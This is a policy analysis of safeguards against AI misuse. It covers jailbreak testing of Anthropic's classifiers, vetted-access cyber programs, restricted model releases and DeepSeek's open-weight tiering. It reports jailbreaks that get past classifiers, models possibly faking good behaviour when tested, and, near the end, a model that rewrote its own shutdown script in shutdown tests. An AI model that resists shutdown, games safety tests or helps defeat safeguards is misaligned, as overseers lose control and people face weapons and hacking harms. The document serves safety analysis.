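The model's assumption that attempts are independent is weaker, because attackers talk to each other. Suppose half of them find a working jailbreak on a forum, so that the safeguards don't slow them down, while the other half need five times as long. The average multiplier is still 3, but the first half would have 0.9 expected successes and the second half 0.18, so the uplift would be 0.72 instead of 0.24. A company that reported only the average would miss this difference. Clymer and colleagues partly guard against the problem by keeping the whole spread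 of evasion times and by having the red team search the internet and black markets.

The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, with or without the assistant. But a famous jailbreak might encourage people who would never have tried otherwise. If the assistant attracted 50 more attempts of the same kind from such people, expected successes would rise to 0.9 and uplift to 0.54, even though each new attacker would still be working at a third of full speed.

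The assistant also has to behave the same way in the test as in real use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument is harder to rely on now that models so often suspect they are being tested. They also argued that even if a model had bad goals of its own, those goals would be unlikely to lead it to help novices make weapons, and this argument has held up better.

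### What Anthropic's classifiers stop

Anthropic has published enough about one kind of safeguard to compare it with the invented numbers. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and answers in each category, which the team translated, reworded and disguised. One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

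The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a linear probe to screen every exchange. The probe is a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that assesses the request and answer together.

| | First generation (2025) | Successor (2026) |
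|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Blocked 95.6% of 10,000 machine-written attempts; the model alone blocked 14% | No directly comparable test |
| Human attackers | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of a public challenge | One serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

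The 95.6% figure is the share of attempts blocked, and one attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a classifier that catches one disguised request will probably catch similar ones, so repeating the same trick won't help much. A novice who wants to make a weapon also needs many good answers, which is why Anthropic's human tests focus on universal jailbreaks.

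In the first of those tests, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the public challenge, which followed in February 2025. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't repair any weaknesses during the week.

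The prototype test also exposed a fault in the code connecting the classifiers to the model. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. When Sharma and colleagues investigated, they found that the software sometimes kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. A company therefore has to test the whole system it will run, including the code that connects the safeguards to the model.

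Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness in the successor as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They found one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That looks like a big improvement, but one is a very small number to go on. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

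Whether testing finds universal jailbreaks also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty program found none in an intermediate version of the system either, but expert red-teamers outside the program found them in that version with substantial effort and automated tools.

In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the time it takes to find a jailbreak matters more than the number of weaknesses. People who found universal jailbreaks for the older design reported spending 27 hours on average. The only universal jailbreak found for an intermediate version, which read requests and answers together, took 100 hours. In the invented case, at 40 hours a week, a one-time delay of 27 hours would reduce uplift only from 1.44 to about 1.27, and 100 hours would reduce it to about 0.82. Both figures are too pessimistic in some respects, because most participants never found a universal jailbreak,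 novices would take longer than the people who did, and a real company would be banning accounts in the meantime.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore end up with a less capable model than the unprotected one, which the uplift model doesn't account for. But since the loss varied so much, somebody will probably find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

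### The cost to honest users

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, so on that comparison the successor refuses about a third less. One of their intermediate versions refused only 0.036% but needed roughly eight times as much computing. The reduction in computing is therefore much better established than the reduction in refusals.

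At a rate of 0.05%, the classifiers would refuse 5,000 out of 10 million exchanges. If 100 of the exchanges were really dangerous and the classifiers caught 95, about 98% of the refusals would affect innocent people. A company that banned customers after a single refusal would mostly ban innocent ones, which is a good reason to wait for a pattern, as Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer does.

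The wrongful refusals won't affect everyone equally either. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with separate classifiers, they found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Most people never ask about toxins, so a low rate of wrongful refusals across all traffic could still be a serious nuisance to a virologist.

The problem would be worse for a repair model, because its honest users routinely discuss security flaws, whereas few customers have any reason to ask about the weapons these classifiers screen for. The company couldn't assume a wrongful refusal rate near 0.05% and would have to measure the rate on real repair work.

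### After release

A safeguard that passes its tests in January may be much weaker by June. Many more people can attack a released model than worked on the red team, and they have more time and share what they find. In the public challenge, the safeguards held for the first five days, but attackers later broke them.

Developers can make safeguards stronger too. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the gains held only for certain models and kinds of request.

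A fortyfold increase in the time needed to break the safeguards may not reduce the risk by much if that time was very short to begin with. Suppose it rose from 12 minutes to 8 hours. In the invented case, an attacker who spends those 8 hours once and then works for a month has lost only one working day, so uplift would fall from 1.44 to 1.39. A novice would need longer than AISI's experts, unless someone with similar expertise on a forum had already done the work.

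In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues set a one-month limit as a stand-in for however long a developer needs to respond when safeguards fail. To check whether a month was short enough, they simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and every safeguard stops working. With their example inputs, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, which left time to fix the problem or withdraw the assistant.

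That delay depends on the shape of the success curve. In the invented case every week of work counts the same, so the risk jumps as soon as the jailbreak appears. One month at the unprotected rate and eleven at the protected rate give an uplift of 0.34 for the year, over the limit of 0.3. If the company fixed the problem within a week, the total would be about 0.26. A company whose estimate is close to its limit therefore has to respond faster or start with stronger safeguards.

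The claim that the developer will keep the safeguards in place may have the weakest evidence in the case. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's procedural commitments and the judgment that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. Companies have changed such commitments before, when competition made them expensive. A classifier that annoys customers also costs the developer money every day, and the developer's accounts don't show the attacks it prevents. An assessor could ask for firmer evidence, such as a published log of every change to the classifiers' settings.

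### Threats that break the argument

Clymer and colleagues intend their case for one kind of threat. Several others break it, each at a different step:

| Threat | Why the argument fails |
|---|---|
| An attacker who needs only a few answers and a few hours | The damage is over before anyone can respond |
| A government or a well-funded group of experts | The case only shows that the red team is better than novices with less than $30,000 |
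| A thief who takes the weights | The classifiers and account bans stay behind on the company's servers |
| A model that does harm on its own initiative | The case assumes that helping novices is the only route to harm |

Some safeguards remain in place when a model's weights are copied, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models but might not last through fine-tuning. Someone who stole the weights and had suitable data might train the model on what the developer had left out.

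Much of hacking belongs in the first row. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. A company that copied their safety case for the repair model could follow every step correctly and still learn nothing about the most likely kind of attack.

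The company could try to build a different case. This would require safeguards that act during the conversation, since a ban the next morning would come too late, and a red team that measured how often an attack finished before the safeguards acted. The company could also argue that the model makes the attackers' targets stronger, an approach Clymer and colleagues mention but leave out of their example. In the invented case, if repairs reduced every attacker's chance of success by 40%, the expected successes with the protected assistant would fall from 0.6 to 0.36, and the uplift would be zero.

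That second argument requires evidence that hospitals install the patches before attackers use the same flaws. The company won't have that evidence at launch. Until it does, its protection against a five-hour attack depends largely on who can open an account.

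## Who is given access

Under access control, the company looks at facts about the user instead of guessing their intent from the wording of a request. These facts are harder to fake. An attacker needs only a few seconds to invent a reason for wanting an exploit, but much longer to fake an employer, a passport and a record of published security research, and somebody may check them.

A user's identity and qualifications are only indirect evidence of intent. A passport shows who somebody is and a certificate shows what they have studied, but neither shows what they will do with an exploit. Knowing who users are can still deter misuse, because people who have given their real names know that the police could find them. It also makes bans more effective, because an anonymous attacker can simply open another account.

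### Credentials for categories of knowledge

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Under Wybitul's proposal, a developer would deal with such questions as follows:

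1. Experts divide a sensitive subject into small pieces of knowledge and sort them into categories by risk.
2. The developer chooses a credential for each category.
3. As the model writes an answer, software checks which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and explains how to get access. If the software is unsure about the category, the system might produce the answer but log it and review it before sending it.

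In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. It would deter some people and leave a record for investigators, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

This should make it harder to split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, because the innocent-sounding ones would need a credential too.

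The proposal can reduce wrongful refusals if the developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, since honest users gain an option and lose nothing. That seems right for honest users, but it adds a risk for everyone else, because attackers could forge a certificate to gain access that a blanket refusal would deny them. Wybitul proposes making the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers, though a few would still not be deterred.

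A developer could also require credentials for questions that its model now answers for anyone. This would make the model safer, but honest users would lose some time. Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

The proposal has several weak points, most of which Wybitul acknowledges. Some dangerous projects may require only knowledge that ordinary work also requires, so there is no separate dangerous part to restrict. The repair recipe has this problem. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates. The sorting software will make mistakes, and in 2025 nobody had tested any of Wybitul's suggested designs for this purpose. The safest design uses a separate model for each level of access, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of them.

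### Forms in use

In computer security, companies now use simpler versions of this idea. They may restrict a model to handpicked partners or let professionals apply for a version that refuses fewer requests. They often start with a small group and widen access in stages.

Anthropic's publicly available models block most security work, but verified defenders encounter fewer blocks, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon, after going through verification. Since October 6, 2026, the program has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

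| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only, reviewed together with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
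| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team has to document its organization's security program, confirm that the owners of the systems authorize each test, and show evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

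It makes sense to demand more proof from people doing more advanced work. Irregular points out that far fewer people need expert-level techniques than basic ones, and that most of those people work for known organizations. A strict check at that level therefore inconveniences few people, most of whom can pass it.

In August, many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue switches off the filters around a general-purpose model, while Daybreak Red is the only way to get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced, sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed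 1.5% with the filters on and only 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

So OpenAI had to build a second model to give these researchers what they wanted. That model is a better target for thieves than the ordinary one, because OpenAI has already removed many of the refusals they would otherwise have to train away.

### Three restricted releases

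Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, and gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company hoped to give defenders "a durable advantage" (Cyber Magazine, 2026). In June it added about 150 organizations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company didn't open the model to everyone because that would require very robust safeguards against misuse, which no developer had yet built as far as Anthropic knew.

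On September 30, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By November, Google was offering vetted defenders a version without the usual restrictions on hacking through its Fairwind Program.

OpenAI followed on November 5 with GPT-6 Cyber. Researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Fortune's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to a small group of approved customers because attackers could use it. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

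Widening access in stages is safer than opening it all at once, but a first stage without abuse is weak evidence that the next will be safe. If 50 organizations use a model for a month and none abuses it, the true rate of abuse could still be as high as 6% a month (at that rate, the chance of seeing no abuse is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%). The first customers are also usually the ones the company trusts most, so their record may not predict how later customers will behave.

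### What the head start delivered

Defenders benefit from early access only if they fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic expected models with hacking skills comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's to become more common within six to 12 months of Project Glasswing's June expansion, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Only about two months after the expansion, OpenAI delayed Astra because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests, Axios reported.

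Outsiders can check part of the result because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On November 2, the ledger listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 that it sent directly without that review.

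Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4%.

Anthropic's own total is 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference from VulnCheck's total to what each counted. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported flaw that had since been patched, whether or not the maintainers had replied.

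The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November. But Anthropic's total rose by 208 over the same period, from the September figure of 421 given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The claim that repairs have stalled therefore looks doubtful.

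The larger count still shows a growing backlog. These are Anthropic's totals, with the May figures as posted at Openwall (2026), a site for security news:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers doubled the share of flaws they had patched, while the number of reports waiting tripled. Some of those reports are probably wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, he rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and was undecided on nine. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers had rated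 only 51.3% that way.

Human work limits how quickly flaws can be patched. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a company update quoted by skybrian. AI can help with patching, but perhaps less than with finding flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with trusted-access settings, on six complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program unchanged, though newer ones may do better.

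The ledger leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products, though these fixes may be the program's main success. Mozilla shipped a single version of Firefox with 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos, according to devtake. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic put the total found through Glasswing between April and July at more than 129,000 flaws, according to the Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026). A number that large is hard to interpret without a matching count of repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this objection because each entry has a digital fingerprint that lets readers check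 later whether Anthropic has changed its account of a flaw.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. The number could also be low because defenders heard about the flaws first.

Glasswing seems to have helped large companies with their own engineers much more than volunteer projects, and it hasn't yet produced the promised advantage. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the program had not achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". But the slow repairs are also an argument for restricting access. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same software while the maintainers were still working through their reports.

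### Five harmful users

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 applicants for its repair model, and 100 of them intend harm. The screening admits 95% of the honest applicants and 5% of the harmful ones:

- harmful users admitted: 100 × 0.05 = 5
- honest users admitted: 999,900 × 0.95 = 949,905
- honest applicants shut out: 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995

The screening keeps out 95 of the 100 people the company is worried about, but it also turns away about 526 honest people for each harmful one. The honest people can still use the ordinary version of the model, which reduces their loss but doesn't remove it.

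Whether this result is good enough depends on what the five could do:

| What each harmful user would do | Expected harm from 100 users, without screening | Expected harm from five users, with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Steal $10,000 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Attack a hospital, with a 1-in-20 chance of success and ten deaths if it succeeds | 50 deaths | 2.5 deaths |
| Try to start a pandemic, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and a million deaths if it succeeds | 100,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths |

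The screening is equally accurate in every row and cuts the expected harm by a factor of 20. For theft, that is probably enough, and the company might relax the checks to let in more honest users. For the hospital attacks, the company would have to compare the expected deaths with the lives that repairs save. In the last row, hardly any benefit from a repair tool could justify the remaining risk.

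Stricter screening doesn't make the last case acceptable either. If the company admitted only 1% of harmful applicants and 60% of honest ones, it would let in one harmful user and turn away about 400,000 honest people. The expected number of deaths would still be 1,000. For a capability that dangerous, the company would have to choose a few users itself instead of screening applications from the public, or not offer it at all.

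More than five harmful users could easily get in, because people can try again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest people who sent the wrong document. But if each harmful applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval per attempt, about 40 of the 100 would get in after up to ten attempts each (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%). This estimate is too pessimistic, since a reviewer who spots a forged certificate once will probably look harder the next time. Anthropic should still record rejected applications and measure how many harmful people it eventually admits, as well as how many pass on the first attempt.

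The five who pass would also tend to be more capable than the other 95. A teenager with a stolen credit card is more likely to fail the checks than a foreign intelligence service that can set up a real company with real employees. The total harm may therefore fall by much less than 95%.

### Accounts that change hands

An attacker can skip the screening by stealing an account that has already passed it, and a company that admits more people gives attackers more accounts to steal. In the example, if attackers stole one in 100,000 honest users' accounts, that would add nine or ten harmful users, twice as many as the screening let in.

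The usual response is to make approved accounts harder to take over. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. Anthropic requires customers in its Defense Access tier to replace their software keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will require phishing-resistant logins. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) notes that organizations using Daybreak Red must manage logins through a central system with a second proof of identity. These measures should stop most ordinary theft. They do much less to stop an approved user from lending out an account, since that user has the key. Anthropic forbids customers from offering the model to others without separate approval, but it can enforce this rule only if it notices a violation.

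Insiders are a related problem, because a company usually vets an organization, which then chooses the people. If 200 organizations each gave 25 employees access, 5,000 people could use the model. If one in 10,000 people intended harm, as in the screening example, there would be about a 39% chance that the 5,000 included at least one such person (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Background checks, limits on the number of users, and records of what each person does all help. That is why Anthropic caps its two most permissive tiers and requires background checks for both.

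Vetting people also does not prevent a model from causing harm on its own, since a reputable customer can still connect it to the wrong network. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase both this risk and the risk of misuse, and advises Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained its newest security model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

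### Privacy and concentrated advantage

Access control links real names to sensitive requests, which Wybitul warns could lead to surveillance and leaks. A hospital that uses the repair model might leave a detailed list of its unpatched flaws on the developer's servers, and that list would be valuable to a thief. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) reports that security professionals in Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in exchange for models without the usual filters.

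Wybitul recommends tools that let a developer study usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic exempts some organizations from its data-retention rule and plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems that they control. These arrangements protect the hospital but may make misuse harder to investigate, since the developer needs those records to identify the user responsible. A developer could reasonably ask for less data from people doing low-risk work and more from people working on exploits, just as the tiers already require stronger proof of identity for riskier work.

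Restricted access also tends to favor large organizations. They have certificates, lawyers and security teams to support their applications, while an independent researcher can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. A talented student in a country without recognized certificates may find it hard to prove that they qualify. If the best tools go first to companies that already have the best defenses, smaller companies could fall further behind, and attackers may turn to them as easier targets.

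Companies have several replies. They can offer the benefits of a model without giving people direct access to it:

- Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them.
- Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their software.
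- OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved security firms can use the models on behalf of their own customers.

The first of these can add to a volunteer's workload, as the curl reports showed, so money for repairs is probably more useful to many projects than further scans. The partner scheme gets help to small firms, but they have to buy it from an approved supplier, which strengthens the large security companies OpenAI picks. Wybitul's suggestion of manual reviews for people who can't get standard credentials would help the student more directly, although somebody would have to pay the reviewers.

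Those without access could at least get a warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a policy proposal, recommends a US clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous new AI abilities and pass it to defenders, to give them as much time as possible to prepare. A small hospital without access to a hacking model can still benefit from knowing that one exists, if it has someone who can install the patches.

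## Releases that cannot be recalled

Vetting users works only while the company runs the model. If the company behind the repair recipe publishes the weights, people can download copies and train the refusals away. The company cannot recall those copies, and its classifiers, monitoring and account bans do not apply to them.

A test of V4 Pro 0813, the flagship open-weight model of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, suggests how much protection a model can lose when people run it without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the test but had no veto over the findings, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026), gives the results. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails around the model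 raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but people who download the weights can leave the guardrails out.

A mistake also lasts longer when a release can't be recalled. In the invented safety case, a month without working safeguards brought the hosted assistant's total for the year to 0.34 extra successful attacks. If the company had published the weights, it couldn't have repaired the safeguards. The total would then be 1.44 every year for as long as attackers found the model useful, or 7.2 over five years. Better defenses could reduce that number, and better harnesses could increase it.

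A company that publishes weights therefore needs stronger evidence than one that offers the same model as a service. It has to consider what people might do with the model over several years, using tools that don't exist yet.

### The value of waiting

A company can't take back a model it has published. If it hosts the model instead, it can still publish it later, and economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value".

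Suppose publishing the repair model would bring a benefit of 10 units a year for three years. There is also a 10% chance that the model is much more dangerous than the tests suggest, in which case publishing it would cause 200 units of harm. The company could host the model for a year first, and publish it only if no such danger appeared:

- publish now: 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 10
- wait a year: 0.9 × 20 = 18

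Waiting is better, even though the expected benefit of publishing now is larger than the expected harm. To justify an irreversible step, the company has to show both that the benefits exceed the risks and that acting now is better than acting later.

This calculation assumes that the year of hosting would certainly reveal the danger. If it would reveal it only with probability *d*, the value of waiting is:

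0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (1 − d) × (20 − 200) = 18d

Waiting then beats publishing only if *d* is above about 56%. If the company delayed the release and learned nothing, it would lose a year of benefits and run the same risk afterwards. Waiting is therefore justified only if the company uses the time for testing, or if the delay helps in some other way, such as by giving hospitals time to patch their software.

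### The case for openness

Waiting to release weights has a downside, because people can do things with them that they can't do with a hosted model. Researchers can study how the model works inside, retrain it, and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. Mehta and colleagues were able to test their training method because somebody had published a suitable model. Outsiders can also check what a developer says about its model, and smaller companies can build products without depending on a competitor.

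Open weights can help defenders too. A hospital could run the repair model on its own machines without going through vetting or sharing a list of its unpatched flaws.

Nobody can switch off a model once its weights have been downloaded, which protects honest users as well as attackers. During the US export restrictions of June 2026, for example, a foreign hospital that relied on downloaded weights could have kept using them.

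These are good reasons to publish most models. They are much weaker for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, because cheaper products and faster research wouldn't make up for one.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek has tried to keep the benefits of openness while setting some limits. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews, explains that hosted release and open-weight release now need separate approvals, so a model approved for DeepSeek's website and programming interface doesn't automatically qualify for download.

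The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, testers have to answer three questions, as 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available for that kind of release bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

For an open release, DeepSeek repeats the tests with its service-level guardrails switched off, because that is how a downloader could run the model.

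DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. It does this separately for each area, since a model with mediocre overall scores might still be among the best at hacking. The tiers work as follows, according to the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
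|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

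DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to judge how close the remaining risk is to a level it considers unacceptable. It takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each of the five kinds of red line takes account of where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

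The policy gets several important things right. It requires separate approvals, so a good record as a hosted service doesn't count as proof that the weights are safe. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, which rules out relying mainly on its own filters. The policy also keeps the teams that test models independent of those that release them.

It is harder to see how a staged release would work. DeepSeek could give the weights to a few trusted laboratories first, but a single leak would end its control over who gets them next.

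After release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its models and to take complaints. This should help DeepSeek make better decisions about its next model, but it can't do much about the one people already have. License terms won't stop a criminal either, and DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT license, which places almost no limits on what people do with the weights.

### When the reference models improve

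DeepSeek compares each model with the best ones available at the time, so the boundaries between tiers move. Suppose a model scores 60 on a hacking test and never changes:

| | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier of the model that scores 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 45 | 58 | L3 |
| In six months | 55 | 75 | L2 |
| In a year | 65 | 85 | L1 |

After a year, DeepSeek could publish the weights under its standard procedure, although the model would be just as good at hacking as before.

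Relative tiers are sensible because if people can already download a model that scores 65, one that scores 60 probably gives attackers little they don't already have. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, for which researchers have a six-step framework. Relative tiers are also practical, because testers can compare two models on the same tasks without first agreeing on how much ability is too much.

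The drawback is that the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone else. If a rival publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek's next model could be just as dangerous in absolute terms and still fall into L1. DeepSeek would still do the standard assessment and could decide that the risk was unacceptable, but the policy doesn't call for a red-line analysis at that tier.

Careful developers could also raise the standard gradually. If several companies took turns publishing models that scored 5 points above the best open one, eight releases would take the open frontier from 45 to 85, and each company could truthfully say it had added only 5 points. DeepSeek has anticipated part of this problem, since its risk estimates have to record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. The red lines should also help if they stay fixed while the reference models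 improve.

The moving tiers can also make the policy stricter. If DeepSeek already has the strongest open-weight model, any successor that is at least as good will be L2 or higher.

The closed reference group is hard to measure in practice. Some of the strongest models are available only to vetted customers, and the public versions of others block most hacking requests. If DeepSeek tested only the public versions, it would underestimate what the best closed models can do and might put its own model in L3 too early. That mistake would be on the cautious side, but the tier would then depend on how strict other companies' filters were.

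The tiers also measure ability much better than behavior. Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested, so the model would probably be L1. But in shutdown tests, it rewrote the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them. 范 adds that the model had only limited ability to copy itself or act covertly for long, so the rewriting probably wasn't an immediate danger. The model also often detected that it was being tested, which makes both percentages hard to interpret.

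DeepSeek's AI risk management policy distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that tends to do so, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Putting a model in a higher tier because it resisted shutdown would be consistent with that distinction, even if its hacking and biology scores were unremarkable.

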